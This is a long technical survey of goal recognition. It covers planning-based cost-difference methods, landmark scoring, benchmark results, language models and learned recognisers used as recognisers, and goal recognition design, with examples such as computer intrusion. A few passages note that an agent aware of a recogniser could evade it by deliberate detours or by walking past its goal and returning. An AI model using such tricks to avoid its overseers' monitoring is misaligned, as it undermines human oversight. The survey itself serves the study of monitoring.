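The new probabilistic method's first choice was better than the older method's early in the plan and worse later. Zhang and colleagues attribute the later result to the test data, in which the agents followed optimal plans, because the older method searches for such plans and the new one does not assume them. The last column unfairly compares a shortlist of three with the older method's single guess, but a shortlist would be useful to an observer who can investigate further. After a fifth of the plan, though, the right meal was missing from the shortlist four times out of five. The new method took 23.9 seconds per problem on average, against 5.1 for the older one.

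The results depended heavily on how soon the plans diverged. In Monroe, a standard test problem with ten types of goal, most plans differ after a few actions. After a fifth of the plan, the new method's top three goals included the right one 90% of the time, and after 30% both methods were always right. Zhang and colleagues left out the problems that took the older method more than 500 seconds.

The new model also favours short plans. In the kitchen tests, it treated every stage of a plan as equally likely to be the current one. A plan of five steps has six possible stages, counting the one before it starts, and a plan of fourteen steps has fifteen. If both fit the same four observed actions, this part of the calculation makes the short plan 2.5 times as likely. This would lower the probability of a long attack in its early stages relative to that of a short, innocent task with the same opening.

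Irrelevant actions are a more serious problem for the older recogniser. It had correctly identified a record of someone making spaghetti carbonara, but when Zhang and colleagues inserted one step in which the cook added milk to another pan, it inferred that the cook was also making vanilla pudding. When the extra step was adding spaghetti to a third pan, it found no explanation. The new framework can in theory give the right goal a positive probability in such cases, but only with a planner that can insert actions from outside the hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues did not have such a planner, so they could not test their solution.

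## An agent on a grid: goal recognition with a planner

A recogniser that builds plans from single actions can usually accommodate an unnecessary step, such as the extra spaghetti that made the hierarchical recogniser fail. Ramírez and Geffner (2009) had already shown, in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, how to turn an ordinary planner into such a recogniser. It needs a domain model and a list of candidate goals, but no plan library.

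### Keeping the goals that fit

In a plan library, a goal explains the observations if one of its listed plans contains them. Ramírez and Geffner kept this definition but replaced the listed plans with optimal ones, the plans a perfectly rational agent with that goal might follow. A plan contains the observations if the observed actions occur in it in the same order, with or without other actions in between. For example, the plan "a, b, c, d, e, a" contains "b, d, a" but not "b, d, c". The recogniser keeps only the candidate goals that have an optimal plan containing the observations.

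In the smallest example, an agent starts in room A of a building and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees the agent go from A to B and later from F to G. Some shortest routes to I and to K include both moves, but no shortest route to C does. The recogniser therefore drops C and reports a tie between I and K.

A goal can have a huge number of optimal plans, so listing them is impractical. Instead, the planner finds the lowest cost of reaching the goal by any plan and the lowest cost by a plan that contains the observations. If the two are equal, the goal remains a candidate.

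Ramírez and Geffner tried this on 2,447 problems from four planning domains. In one domain, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, and the observer has about 20 candidate words. On average, 10.3 words fitted when the observer had a sample of 10% of the actions, and 1.24 fitted when it had all of them. An exact answer took 20 minutes or more. A shortcut based on simplified plans, in which actions never make anything false, took less than half a second. The two methods agreed on 74% to 94% of the words that either kept, depending on how much of the plan was in the sample.

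The domain model also lets the observer use the absence of an action as evidence. If the observer would certainly have noticed an action but did not see it, Ramírez and Geffner suggest deleting it from the model so that the planner cannot use it. This makes sense once the plan is over, but with only a prefix it would also rule out steps the agent has yet to take.

The main weakness of the 2009 version is that it only accepts or rejects goals, so one wasted step can rule out the true goal. Ramírez and Geffner called this a critical aspect of their model and suggested weighting each goal by how much the plan's cost rises when the plan has to fit the observations.

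### Two costs for each goal

They extended this idea to assign probabilities to goals in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010). The method first writes the observations into the domain model, so the planner needs no changes.

Suppose the observer in the office has seen an account open the customer table and export it. The observer adds two marker facts to the model. Opening the table now also makes marker 1 true, and exporting it makes marker 2 true if marker 1 already is. No action makes a marker false, so marker 2 is true at the end of a plan exactly when the plan contains both observed actions in that order. A longer record needs one marker for each observed action, but the observer only has to check the last one at the end. If an action occurs twice in the record, the observer treats the second occurrence as a new action with a different name.

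The planner then runs twice for each candidate goal G. In one run it has to reach G with the last marker true, which gives c(G, O), the cheapest cost in line with the observations O. In the other it has to reach G with the last marker false, which gives c(G, not O), the cheapest cost otherwise. The *cost difference* is

Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

In the lecture slides *Planning and Plan Recognition*, Geffner (2011) explains that a goal predicts the observed actions worst when an agent pursuing that goal has to take a detour to perform them, and best when the agent would have to take a detour to avoid them.

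The second half of that explanation is the reason for running the planner with the marker false. Suppose an agent that cannot move diagonally takes one step up, and the three possible goals all lie higher up, one straight ahead, one to the left and one to the right. The step is on a shortest route to each goal, so it adds nothing to the cost of reaching any of them. But an agent heading for the left or right goal could have started sideways without lengthening its route, whereas any other first move towards the goal straight ahead is a detour. The cost difference is therefore lowest for the goal straight ahead, which becomes the most likely.

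E-Martín, R-Moreno and Smith (2015), in *A Fast Goal Recognition Technique based on Interaction Estimates*, work through a similar case and call the result "somewhat counterintuitive". It seems right, though, because an agent with no equally good alternative was more likely to make that move. They add that the distinction rarely matters, because most goals have several optimal plans and usually at least one of them omits an observed action, so avoiding the observations doesn't raise the plan's cost. When they instead subtracted the lowest cost of any plan for the goal, they reported the same results in all but one of six domains, and the planner generally finished sooner. Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, use this simpler form and treat it as effectively the same.

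To turn costs into probabilities, Ramírez and Geffner assume that behaviour becomes exponentially less likely as it becomes more expensive. This is called a Boltzmann distribution. P(O | G) is proportional to e^(−β c(G, O)), and P(not O | G) is proportional to e^(−β c(G, not O)). The two have to add up to 1, which gives

P(O | G) = e^(−βΔ) / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

The positive number β (beta) expresses how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. If β is close to zero, costs hardly matter and the likelihoods are all close to 0.5. If β is large, the agent almost always takes the cheaper course. With β = 1, the likelihoods are:

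| Relation of the observations to the goal | Cost difference | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Every plan for the goal contains them | −∞ | 1 |
| Avoiding them costs 2 extra | −2 | 0.88 |
| Both courses cost the same | 0 | 0.5 |
| Performing them costs 1 extra | 1 | 0.27 |
| Performing them costs 3 extra | 3 | 0.05 |
| No plan for the goal contains them | ∞ | 0 |

Bayes' rule then combines these likelihoods with the priors to give the posterior, the probability of each goal after the observations.

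In the office, the planner finds no way to reach either goal without the four shared opening steps, so both likelihoods are 1 and the odds again do not change.

### A crooked walk to E

The paper's main example is an agent on an 11 by 11 grid. The agent starts in the middle of the bottom row and has six possible goals, marked A to F. A horizontal or vertical step has length 1 and a diagonal step has length √2. The agent eventually reaches E, but not by a shortest route. The observer sees every step and updates the probabilities as the walk goes on, so this is recognition from a true prefix. The 2009 rule would eliminate all six goals, because no shortest route to any of them contains the whole walk.

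After step 6, the planner finds these costs for goal A:

c(A, O) = 7 + 3√2 ≈ 11.24

c(A, not O) = 1 + 5√2 ≈ 8.07

Δ(A, O) = 6 − 2√2 ≈ 3.17

The agent could have reached A in five diagonal steps and one straight one. Counting the steps already taken, the shortest route to A now has three diagonal steps and seven straight ones, which makes it longer by 6 − 2√2, or about 3.17. For C the difference is 2(√2 − 1), or about 0.83. With β = 1, the likelihood of the walk is 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C, so if the priors are equal, C is about 7.5 times as likely as A. Both likelihoods are below 0.5, so the walk is a detour for either goal.

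The leading goals change several times during the walk. They are A, B and C until step 3, and C and D after step 7. E leads alone only after step 11. An observer choosing a cell to guard at step 7 would have chosen C or D, despite having seen every move up to then.

The size of the lead also depends heavily on β. At step 6, C is about 2.3 times as likely as A if β is 0.5, and about 91 times as likely if β is 2. With equal priors, the order of the goals is the same for any β, so an observer who only wants a ranking doesn't need an accurate value. With unequal priors, the order can change. If agents went to A ten times as often as to C, A would still be slightly ahead at β = 1 but far behind at β = 2. An observer who wants to intervene when a goal passes some threshold, such as 90%, needs a realistic value of β, which the domain model does not provide.

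### Twenty words and fifteen attacks

Ramírez and Geffner tested the 2010 method in six domains, with equal priors and a cost of 1 for every action. Three of the domains were the word-building blocks, a grid with locked cells and keys, and deliveries by truck and plane. They translated the other three by hand from earlier researchers' plan libraries into domain models. In one of these, an intruder attacks a set of servers. In another, the observer guesses a student's activity from movements around a campus, and in the third, the observer guesses which meal someone is preparing in a kitchen.

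Each result is an average over 15 problems. The observations were samples, not prefixes. The table gives the *spread*, the average number of goals tied as most likely, for a planner that finds optimal plans:

| Share of actions seen | Words: spread (of 20 goals) | Words: time | Intrusion: spread (of 15 goals) | Intrusion: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 20 minutes | 1.8 | 26 seconds |
| 30% | 3.25 | 21 minutes | 1.13 | 73 seconds |
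| 50% | 2.23 | 24 minutes | 1 | 104 seconds |
| 70% | 1.27 | 30 minutes | 1 | 188 seconds |
| 100% | 1.13 | 35 minutes | 1 | 179 seconds |

In both domains the true goal was always among those tied. Words share letters, so many of the stacking actions fit several words. The intrusion problems were much easier. Their plans had about 18 steps, so a 10% sample contained about two actions, which were nearly enough to identify one goal out of 15. This is probably because every action in this model applies to a particular server, so a single action from anywhere in the plan can reveal a target.

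Another goal can also get a higher likelihood than the true goal even when the agent behaves optimally. This happens if every optimal plan for the other goal includes the observed actions but some optimal plans for the true goal do not. With 10% of the actions observed, the true goal was among the top-ranked goals in 90% of the problems in the delivery domain and 75% in the key domain.

E-Martín and colleagues reran the method on newly generated problems from the same domains and found more goals tied. With 10% or 30% of the actions, about 11.5 words were tied, and with 50% about four. In the intrusion domain, about 4.5 goals were tied at 10% and 30%, but at 50% almost always only one was left. They repeated the test with true prefixes and report essentially the same results. This is encouraging for an observer who needs an early answer, though the result depends on how soon the plans for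 different goals start to differ.

### The price of two planner runs

With 20 candidate words, the planner has to solve 40 problems. Ramírez and Geffner also tried LAMA, a planner that does not guarantee optimal plans. When they let it search for four minutes per recognition problem, the answers matched those of the optimal planner in nearly every case. When LAMA stopped at its first plan, it needed only four to six seconds for an intrusion problem, and the true goal was still always among the leaders. In the word domain this version took 53 seconds, and the true word was never among the leaders when 10% of the plan was observed. Even with the complete plan, it was among them in only 73% of the problems. A first plan may contain unnecessary steps, and an error of one or two steps in either cost is enough to change the ranking.

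Meneguzzi and colleagues prove that computing the cost-difference answer exactly is PSPACE-complete, the same complexity class as planning itself. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the costs without planning. Meneguzzi and colleagues use linear programs to compute lower bounds on the costs, while E-Martín and colleagues estimate them from a graph of which facts and actions are reachable at each stage. In the word domain, the graph method took one or two seconds, against 8 to 12 minutes for the optimal planner. However, in problems with 10% and 30% of the actions observed, it put the true word among the leaders only 13% of the time, while the optimal planner always did. Other recognisers count *landmarks*, the facts or actions that every plan for a goal must include. The language models that Gusmão and colleagues tested read the problem in a single pass, with no planning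 search. The original approach is still used where accuracy matters more than speed. For example, Persiani and Hellström's 2026 method computes the costs of two optimal plans for every goal.

Library-based recognisers had trouble with interleaved plans, but a planner handles them easily. The observer makes "steal from server 1 and vandalise server 2" a candidate goal, and the planner finds a joint plan, including any steps that serve both aims. The difficulty is instead the number of candidates. The intrusion model allows three types of attack on up to 20 machines, or 60 single aims. There are 36,050 combinations of up to three of these aims, which would require 72,100 planner runs. At the speed of LAMA's quick version, each new answer would take between two and a half and four hours.

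### What the observer has to know already

Meneguzzi and colleagues note that the standard definition of the task assumes that the agent's true goal is on the list. The posterior probabilities always add up to 1, so some candidate looks good even when they all fit badly. If A and C were the only candidates on the grid, C would have a posterior of 88% after step 6, although an agent going to C would produce such a walk only 30% of the time. An observer who also looked at the likelihoods before normalising them would at least see that neither goal explained the walk well.

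The costs are another assumption. Masters and Vered (2021) point out in their survey, *What's the Context?*, that a recogniser usually judges an agent's efficiency by the observer's costs, which may differ from the agent's own. For example, a clerk may sensibly take a longer route through the company's software because the fastest one often crashes, but a model that leaves out the crashes would treat the longer route as a detour. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* extends the cost-difference idea to models that are only approximately correct, but the observer still needs some model to start from.

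Costs also have to reflect things that have little to do with effort. In the office, suppose the account sends the file to the outside address. Every plan for the outside goal includes this step, so its likelihood under that goal is 1. An account making a backup could also have sent the file there first and then to the backup server, at a total cost of 6 instead of 5. With a cost difference of 1 and β = 1, the step's likelihood under the backup goal is 0.27. The step therefore raises the odds of the outside goal against the backup by a factor of only 3.7, from 1:999 to 3.7:999. The factor was 990 in the earlier calculation, which used figures for how often each kind of user picks that address.

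The planner treats sending customer data to a stranger as one superfluous step, no worse than opening the wrong table. The observer could fix this by setting the step's cost at about 6.9 instead of 1, which gives a ratio of 990. Ramírez and Geffner describe costs as implicitly containing information about how likely the agent is to use an action. But this information has to come from records of what people do, and a description of preconditions and effects does not contain it.

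The method also assumes that the agent prefers low-cost plans, though it no longer requires optimal ones. Every detour lowers the likelihood of the agent's real goal and raises that of any goal in the direction of the detour. An agent may take such a detour by accident, but one that knows about the recogniser can take it deliberately. The usual cost-based recogniser doesn't account for deliberate detours because it assumes the keyhole setting.

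### One plan standing for all

A less obvious assumption is that the lowest-cost plan can represent all the others. In principle, the likelihood of the observations under a goal is the total probability of all the plans for that goal that contain them. Ramírez and Geffner replace this total with its largest term. In their example of how this can go wrong, a goal has four plans of equal cost, and only one contains the observed actions. The lowest-cost plans with and without those actions have equal cost, so the method gives the observations a likelihood of 0.5, whereas adding up the plans would give 0.25.

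They consider the approximation reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and the best plan on each side is unique or differs in cost from the rest. Many ordinary tasks do not meet these conditions, because people can do the steps in different orders at the same cost. Suppose a first step begins one of 100 equally low-cost plans for an innocent goal and one of two for a harmful goal. Adding up the plans would make the step 50 times as likely under the harmful goal. An observer who uses the cost difference instead gets 0.5 for both likelihoods and loses a strong early clue.

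The data used to test recognisers contain a similar simplification. The standard problems, which go back to Ramírez and Geffner, contain observations from only one plan for each goal. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) instead generated five plans per goal and tested a landmark-based recogniser on them. In a block-stacking example with half the actions removed, the recogniser identified the goal from only one of the five plans. Across all the problems, they applied a strict standard that required success with all five plans for a goal. By this standard, 93% of the goals that the recogniser returned were correct when it had all the actions, but only 54% were correct when it had half and 13% when it had a tenth. They did not test the cost-difference method, which could do better or worse on such data.

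### Records with gaps and false reports

Ramírez and Geffner say that their 2010 method tolerates "noise", but Masters and Vered point out that the word has two meanings in this field. Ramírez and Geffner use it for inefficient actions that the agent really took, while others use it for reports of actions that never happened. False reports are much harder for the 2010 method to handle, because the planner has to find a plan that includes the reported action. Such a plan may need many extra actions or may not exist, and then the true goal gets a probability close to zero.

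Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea (2016), in *Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited*, changed the method to allow for this. They list faulty sensors, mistakes by the agent and deliberate obfuscation by malware as causes of unreliable records. Their recogniser observes facts instead of actions, because sensors often pick up only an action's effects. It gives every plan π a penalised cost:

V(π) = cost(π) + b₁ × M + b₂ × N

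M is the number of missing observations, which are observable facts that the plan would have made true but that are not in the record. N is the number of noisy observations, which are facts in the record that no action in the plan produces. In the experiments b₁ was 2 and b₂ was 4, so the penalty for each noisy observation was twice the penalty for each missing one.

To have a planner minimise this cost, the method adds two artificial actions for each observation. An "explain" action has cost 0 but requires the observed fact to be true at that point. A "discard" action has cost 4 and requires the fact to be false. The planner must explain or discard every observation, in order, before the plan can end. The cost of each ordinary action also rises by 2 for every observable fact it produces that is not in the record.

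The penalty for gaps can reverse a conclusion. In one example, an agent on a grid is heading for either A or B, and the 2010 method gives B a probability of 65%. But an agent heading for B would have made many more unobserved moves than one heading for A, so the new method ranks A, the true goal, higher.

Sohrabi and colleagues also stopped relying on one best plan. They collect a set of plans for any of the candidate goals, weight each plan, and add up the normalised weights for each goal. The weight of a plan is

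1 − β₀ × V(π) / (sum of V over all the plans in the set)

where β₀ is a constant that the observer can adjust. With β₀ = 1 and a large set, the weights are almost equal. Among 1,000 plans with an average V of 15, a plan with a V of 10 has a weight of 0.9993 and one with a V of 20 has 0.9987. Unless the observer raises β₀, the probability of a goal is then little more than its share of the plans in the set, and the result depends mostly on how the planner chooses them.

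They compared two ways of choosing. One planner found the 1,000 cheapest plans, and another found 50 plans that differed substantially from each other. They tested both, along with the 2010 method, on more than 1,000 problems from four of Ramírez and Geffner's domains, and in half of the test conditions they added two false observations to each record, about 12% of its length. They counted a success, which they call coverage, whenever the true goal was among the most likely or had a probability above 5%:

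| Method | Coverage, all problems | Coverage with false observations |
|---|---|---|
| Ramírez and Geffner (2010) | 59% | 35% |
| 1,000 cheapest plans | 60% | 46% |
| 50 varied plans | 83% | 79% |

The measure is lenient, especially in the campus domain, which has only two goals. If we count only the cases where the true goal came first or tied for first, the average over the noisy conditions falls to 49% for the varied plans and 32% for the 2010 method. By this count, the 2010 method did better on the campus problems with false observations, 93% against 56%. The varied plans gained mainly in the kitchen and grid domains, where false observations had left the 2010 method with almost no correct answers.

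Ramírez and Geffner had reported that their method always placed the true goal among the top-ranked goals in the intrusion domain, but in the new test it did so only 40% of the time, even with complete and accurate records. Sohrabi and colleagues suggest that the method does poorly with long records that do not come entirely from optimal plans. The 1,000-plan version did even worse on these problems because it often ran out of time. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) objects that this version needs so many plans just to match the 2010 results.

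Penalising gaps also biases early recognition towards goals that the agent has nearly reached. Sohrabi and colleagues' records came from finished plans, so any fact missing from a record was one the observer had missed. In a prefix, most of the missing facts belong to steps that the agent has not yet taken, but the formula still penalises each one by 2 points.

The formula also uses the full cost of a plan, without subtracting the lowest cost of reaching the goal when the observations are ignored. Meneguzzi and colleagues give an example of why the subtraction matters. The lowest-cost plan consistent with the observations costs 4 for one goal and 3 for another. The first goal would cost 4 even without the observed action, but that action raises the second goal's cost from 1 to 3. The first goal is therefore the better explanation, although its full cost is higher. Like Zhang and colleagues'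 model, a formula with full costs and a penalty for each remaining step favours short plans over long ones that have just begun.

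## Benchmark tests: how much of a plan must be seen

A recogniser that runs a planner twice for every candidate goal can take twenty minutes to return a result, which is too slow for an observer who wants a new one after each action. In *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019) presented a recogniser that takes less than a second because it doesn't search for plans. They tested it on thousands of problems from 15 planning domains, and other researchers have since used the same collection to compare very different recognisers.

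### Scoring goals by their landmarks

A parcel going from a town to a distant airport must be in a truck at some point and in a plane later. These two facts are landmarks of the goal because every plan must make them true. Pereira and colleagues use landmarks that are single facts or small groups of facts that must be true at the same time.

Finding every landmark is as hard as planning, so the recognizer uses an existing algorithm that finds only some of them. It works backwards from the goal. If all the actions that could make a landmark true share a precondition, that precondition becomes a candidate. The algorithm then deletes every action that achieves the candidate, and if the goal can no longer be reached, the candidate is a landmark. The check is fast because it uses a simplified problem in which actions never make anything false.

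The recogniser counts a landmark as achieved if it was true at the start or if it appears among the preconditions or added facts of an observed action. It also counts any landmarks that must come earlier, which helps when the record has gaps. Each goal then gets a completion score:

completion(G) = average, over the facts g in G, of (achieved landmarks of g / all landmarks of g)

In the paper's example, an agent has six lettered blocks. D is on top of B, E is on top of A, and R and S stand alone on the table. The agent may be building RED, BED or SAD, with the first letter at the top. The observer sees it lift E off A and put E on D.

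RED consists of four facts: nothing is on R (1 of 1 landmarks achieved), R is on E (1 of 3), E is on D (3 of 3) and D is on the table (1 of 3). RED's score is the average of these fractions, 0.67. SAD scores 0.58 and BED 0.54.

Some of these landmarks say little about the goal because several words need them. Pereira and colleagues therefore define a second score, in which each landmark has a weight of 1/n if n candidate goals share it. "D is on the table" belongs to all three words and has a weight of 1/3, "E is on D" belongs to two and has 1/2, and "R is on E" has 1. The score is the weight achieved divided by the goal's total weight:

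| Word | Weight achieved | Total weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED | 3.67 | 6.33 | 0.58 |
| SAD | 3.67 | 8.33 | 0.44 |
| BED | 2.67 | 6.33 | 0.42 |

Pereira and colleagues count this as a correct answer, since the agent was building RED. But the two observed moves don't favour RED over BED, because every plan for either word includes both of them. RED scores higher because R was free from the start, while B had D on top of it. With the same weights, RED would have scored 0.42 and SAD 0.32 before the agent moved.

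SAD's lead over BED on both scores is even odder, because the agent has just put E on D, where SAD needs A. An agent building SAD would have to take E off again. Under the cost-difference method, this would count as a detour of two actions, but a completion score never falls, even when the agent moves away from a goal.

In exchange, the method is fast, because it extracts the landmarks only once per goal and then just counts. In the full word-building domain, with about 20 candidate words, the completion score took 0.14 to 0.25 seconds per problem. Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method averaged more than 1,270 seconds on the same problems. This average is roughly the 20-minute limit Pereira and colleagues had set, so many runs probably never finished.

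With a sample of 10% of the actions, the true word had the highest completion score 40% of the time. This rose to 65% with a sample of 50%. An observer can reduce misses by also accepting goals that score slightly below the top one. When any word within 0.2 of the top score was accepted, the 10% sample was enough to include the true word 86% of the time, but the recogniser then returned almost nine words on average.

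Pereira and colleagues prove that the true goal always has the highest score, possibly tied with others, if the record of actions is complete and accurate and no candidate goal contains another, but the record is complete only after the agent has finished.

### A tenth of the actions or the first tenth

All these percentages refer to sampled observations, which can be much easier to work with than a prefix. The plan for RED, for example, has six actions: take D off B, put D down, take E off A, put E on D, pick up R, and put R on E. A plan for BED can begin with the same four, so an observer who watches from the beginning has to see five of the six actions, or 83% of the plan, to tell the two words apart. If the observer instead gets a sample in which each action has a 30% chance of appearing, the sample includes at least one of the last two actions 51% of the time. A late action is also especially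 useful to a landmark recogniser, which infers the earlier landmarks from it.

Vered, Pereira and colleagues (2018), in *Online Goal Recognition as Reasoning over Landmarks*, ran a test closer to what an early warning requires. They revealed each plan one action at a time, without indicating which action would be the last, and used two measures of how early the recogniser identified the true goal. "Ranked first" is how often the true goal was at the top as the plan unfolded. "Convergence" is the percentage of the plan still to come when the recogniser settled on the true goal, or 0% if it never got the goal right.

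The table sets their results for landmarks alone beside Pereira and colleagues' results with 30% samples. The last column is 100% minus the convergence.

| Domain | 30% sample: true goal among the leaders | Growing prefix: true goal ranked first | Growing prefix: share of plan seen before the answer settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 86% | 73% | 28% |
| Computer intrusion | 94% | 57% | 45% |
| Parcel delivery | 80% | 41% | 60% |
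| Word building | 51% | 38% | 63% |
| Kitchen | 93% | 24% | 76% |

In every row, the recogniser did better with a scattered 30% of the actions than on average over the growing prefix, even though that average includes the last few steps, when the plan is almost complete. The tests also differ in that the sampled one counts ties as successes, and Vered and colleagues used only non-optimal plans. Ties may explain the kitchen result, which is worse than guessing at random among three candidates. Still, the intrusion figures are a reason not to treat the sampled results as a measure of how early the goal can be recognised. Intrusion plans have about 13 actions, and the recogniser's answer settled after about six.

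Vered and colleagues got earlier answers by combining landmarks with limited use of a planner. Their planner-based recogniser, called *goal mirroring*, divides the cost of the best plan for a goal by the cost of the actions so far plus the best way to finish from there. The ratio is 1 if the agent has made no detours, and it falls with each one. The combined version uses landmarks to discard goals that the agent seems to have passed, and runs the planner only for the rest. It settled on an answer earlier than either method alone in all eight planning domains where they tested it. It needed about a third of the plan in the intrusion domain and 42% in the kitchen domain. It also reduced the planner calls per ferry problem from 180 to 35. In seven harder domains, both goal mirroring and the combined version ran out of time.

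Discarding goals risks losing the true one, though. Vered and colleagues assume that agents do not turn back, so the combined version never restores a goal it has dropped. In the parcel domain, the list still included the true goal only 62% of the time, averaged over the steps of the plan. An agent that knew about this rule could avoid recognition by walking past its goal and returning later.

Recognition is even harder when the prefix has gaps. Zhang and colleagues' method identified 44% of meals correctly with its first choice after seeing the first 40% of each kitchen plan. When they randomly removed a fifth of the actions from these prefixes, that share fell to 22%.

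### Five plans for the same goal

Abdelwahed and colleagues tested a landmark recogniser on five plans per goal. They gave each goal a *Version Coverage Score*, the share of its plans from which the recogniser identifies the goal. If the recogniser succeeds with three of the five, the score is 0.6. They counted a goal as correctly recognised only if its score reached a set minimum. They tried several minimums, the strictest of which required success with all five plans.

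The table shows how the results of Pereira and colleagues' landmark method depend on that minimum. Each figure is the average share of returned goals that were correct.

| Share of actions seen | At least one plan of five | At least three | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 31% | 13% |
| 30% | 78% | 61% | 35% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 54% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

Abdelwahed and colleagues conclude that the recogniser depends on the kinds of plan in earlier test collections. They may be right, but the five records for each goal differed in two ways. They came from different plans, and each was missing a different random set of actions. With 10% of a short plan, success can depend on whether one distinctive action was kept. Deleting several random sets of actions from a single plan would have shown how much of the drop was due to chance. These two effects can't be separated using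 the last row, because the landmark method always ranks the true goal first or tied for first when the record is complete.

They also report an "accuracy" of 76% for the strictest standard with 10% of the actions. This is far higher than 13% because they count every wrong goal that the recogniser rejects as a correct judgement. With 20 candidates, a recogniser that returned a single wrong goal would still reject the other 18 wrong ones, so 18 of its 20 judgements would be correct and its accuracy would be 90%. Most other papers in the field, including Pereira and colleagues', use "accuracy" for the share of problems in which the true goal is among those returned.

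### Language models as recognisers

By that more common definition, a recogniser can improve its accuracy by returning more goals, and would always be right if it returned every candidate. Gusmão and colleagues therefore also report the spread and precision in their May 2026 tests of language models. Precision for each problem is 1 divided by the number of goals returned if the true goal is among them, and 0 otherwise.

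They gave each model the domain model, the starting state, the candidate goals and a sample of the agent's actions, with no training or worked examples. The model had to give every goal a probability, list the goals tied for the highest, and then explain its reasoning. The problems came from four domains and had about 14 candidate goals on average. Each cell of the table gives accuracy, precision and spread:

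| Recogniser | 10% of actions | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45%, 39%, 1.3 | 69%, 64%, 1.1 | 99%, 89%, 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67%, 28%, 4.9 | 77%, 54%, 2.7 | 97%, 94%, 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47%, 15%, 4.6 | 45%, 32%, 1.7 | 79%, 66%, 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44%, 16%, 4.1 | 36%, 23%, 2.0 | 45%, 32%, 1.8 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small downloadable model, seems to beat the landmark method easily when little of the plan is visible, but it returned almost five goals per problem and had lower precision than the landmark method, which usually returned one. With the complete plan, GPT-OSS-20B had the highest precision of all the recognisers. GPT-4o barely improved when it saw more of the plan. A fifth recogniser, Alibaba's small Qwen 3.5-9B, often returned no answer and reached only 25% accuracy with the complete plan.

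The test probably understates what language models can do. Gusmão and colleagues asked for the probabilities before the explanation so that the models could not adjust their scores to fit an argument, and they leave open whether the reverse order would help. The amount of text each model produced suggests that it might. GPT-OSS-20B wrote about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem, while GPT-5.4 wrote about 1,200, so GPT-OSS-20B had probably done much more reasoning before it gave its probabilities. Length alone was not enough, however, as Qwen wrote even more. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's most advanced model when they ran the tests, and newer models have appeared since.

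The prompt also did not mention that actions could be missing. A sample with gaps often looks impossible, for instance because the agent puts down a block it never picked up. Qwen sometimes labeled such a sequence impossible and stopped, and GPT-OSS-20B once gave every goal the same probability for this reason. An early-warning test would not have this problem, because a true prefix has no gaps.

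GPT-OSS-20B often worked out which facts were true after the observed actions and favoured the goals that contained them. This works well once the plan is complete, but partway through a plan it leads the model to treat a temporary arrangement as the final one. The models also tended to neglect candidate goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted its scores.

### Recognisers that learn from examples

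Language models have general knowledge from their training. Other recognisers learn about a single domain, so nobody has to write down the preconditions and effects of its actions. In *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022) trained a program to reach each candidate goal in a simulator, rewarding it only when it got there. Over 500 practice runs per goal, the program learned a *Q-function* for that goal, which estimates how much future reward an action brings in a given state. To recognise another agent's goal, the program adds up the values each Q-function gives the agent's observed steps and chooses the goal with the highest total.

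Amado and colleagues tested their learned recogniser on 30 problems with four candidate goals each. With 10% of the steps in a block-stacking domain, it had a precision of 0.82, against 0.25 for Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 planner-based method, which returned many ties. Both found the true goal 90% of the time. The comparison is uneven, because the learned recogniser received the state as well as the action in each observation, while the planner-based method used only the actions. The arrangement of the blocks at one moment can reveal most of what the agent has done so far. When the states were withheld in a grid domain, the learned recogniser's average precision fell from 0.70 to 0.23, below the planner-based method's 0.62, because almost any move on a grid is a good one from some position.

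The Q-functions only work for the goals used in training. *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues, 2022) presents a more flexible system called GRNet, which trains one neural network per domain on 55,000 sampled records to predict which facts make up the agent's goal. The recogniser adds up the predictions for the facts in each candidate goal, so it can handle new combinations of familiar facts without retraining. With 30% of the actions in the word-building domain, it found the true goal 53% of the time, against 39% for landmarks. Across all domains, it took 0.06 seconds on average, against 1.2 for landmarks. However, it needed a lot of training data. In a satellite domain, a network trained on a fifth of the examples was right less than 40% of the time, even with 70% of the actions.

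Chiari and colleagues trained and tested GRNet on samples of whole plans, so its results don't show how well it would work with only a prefix, the opening part of a plan. They note that *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* was unusual in using only prefixes.

Later work has tried to reduce the training that a new goal requires. *ODGR* (Shamir, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) defines a version of the task in which the candidate goals can change while the recogniser is in use. *GRAML* (Shamir and Mirsky, 2025) trains a network to turn each record of actions into a point in an abstract space, with records that lead to the same goal close together and the others far apart. The observer can then add a goal with as little as one example record and compare new records with it by distance. A security team could in principle add a new type of attack this way, but only after recording it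 once.

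## An airport terminal: how long a goal can stay hidden

Every recogniser described so far works from a record of what one agent did. How early it can succeed depends partly on the setting, because two goals are hard to tell apart while their plans coincide. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) therefore asked how far an agent could get in a given setting before its goal became clear, and how the people in charge of the setting could change it to make the goal clear sooner. An analyst can work out both answers before any agent arrives. A fuller account by Keren and colleagues (2019) also covers missing sensors and agents that waste steps.

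Their main example is an airport terminal where the staff want to know whether a passenger is heading for the domestic or the international gates. The floor is a grid with columns A to E and rows 1 to 5. Passengers enter at C1, in the middle of the bottom row. The domestic gates are in the top left corner, at A5, and the international gates are in the top right corner, at E5. Each step moves a passenger one cell up, down, left or right. A shortest route to either corner has six steps, four up and two sideways.

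### The longest ambiguous prefix

Each candidate goal has a set of permitted plans, which in the 2014 paper are the optimal ones. A prefix p is ambiguous if two different candidate goals each have a permitted plan that begins with p. Worst-case distinctiveness (WCD) is then

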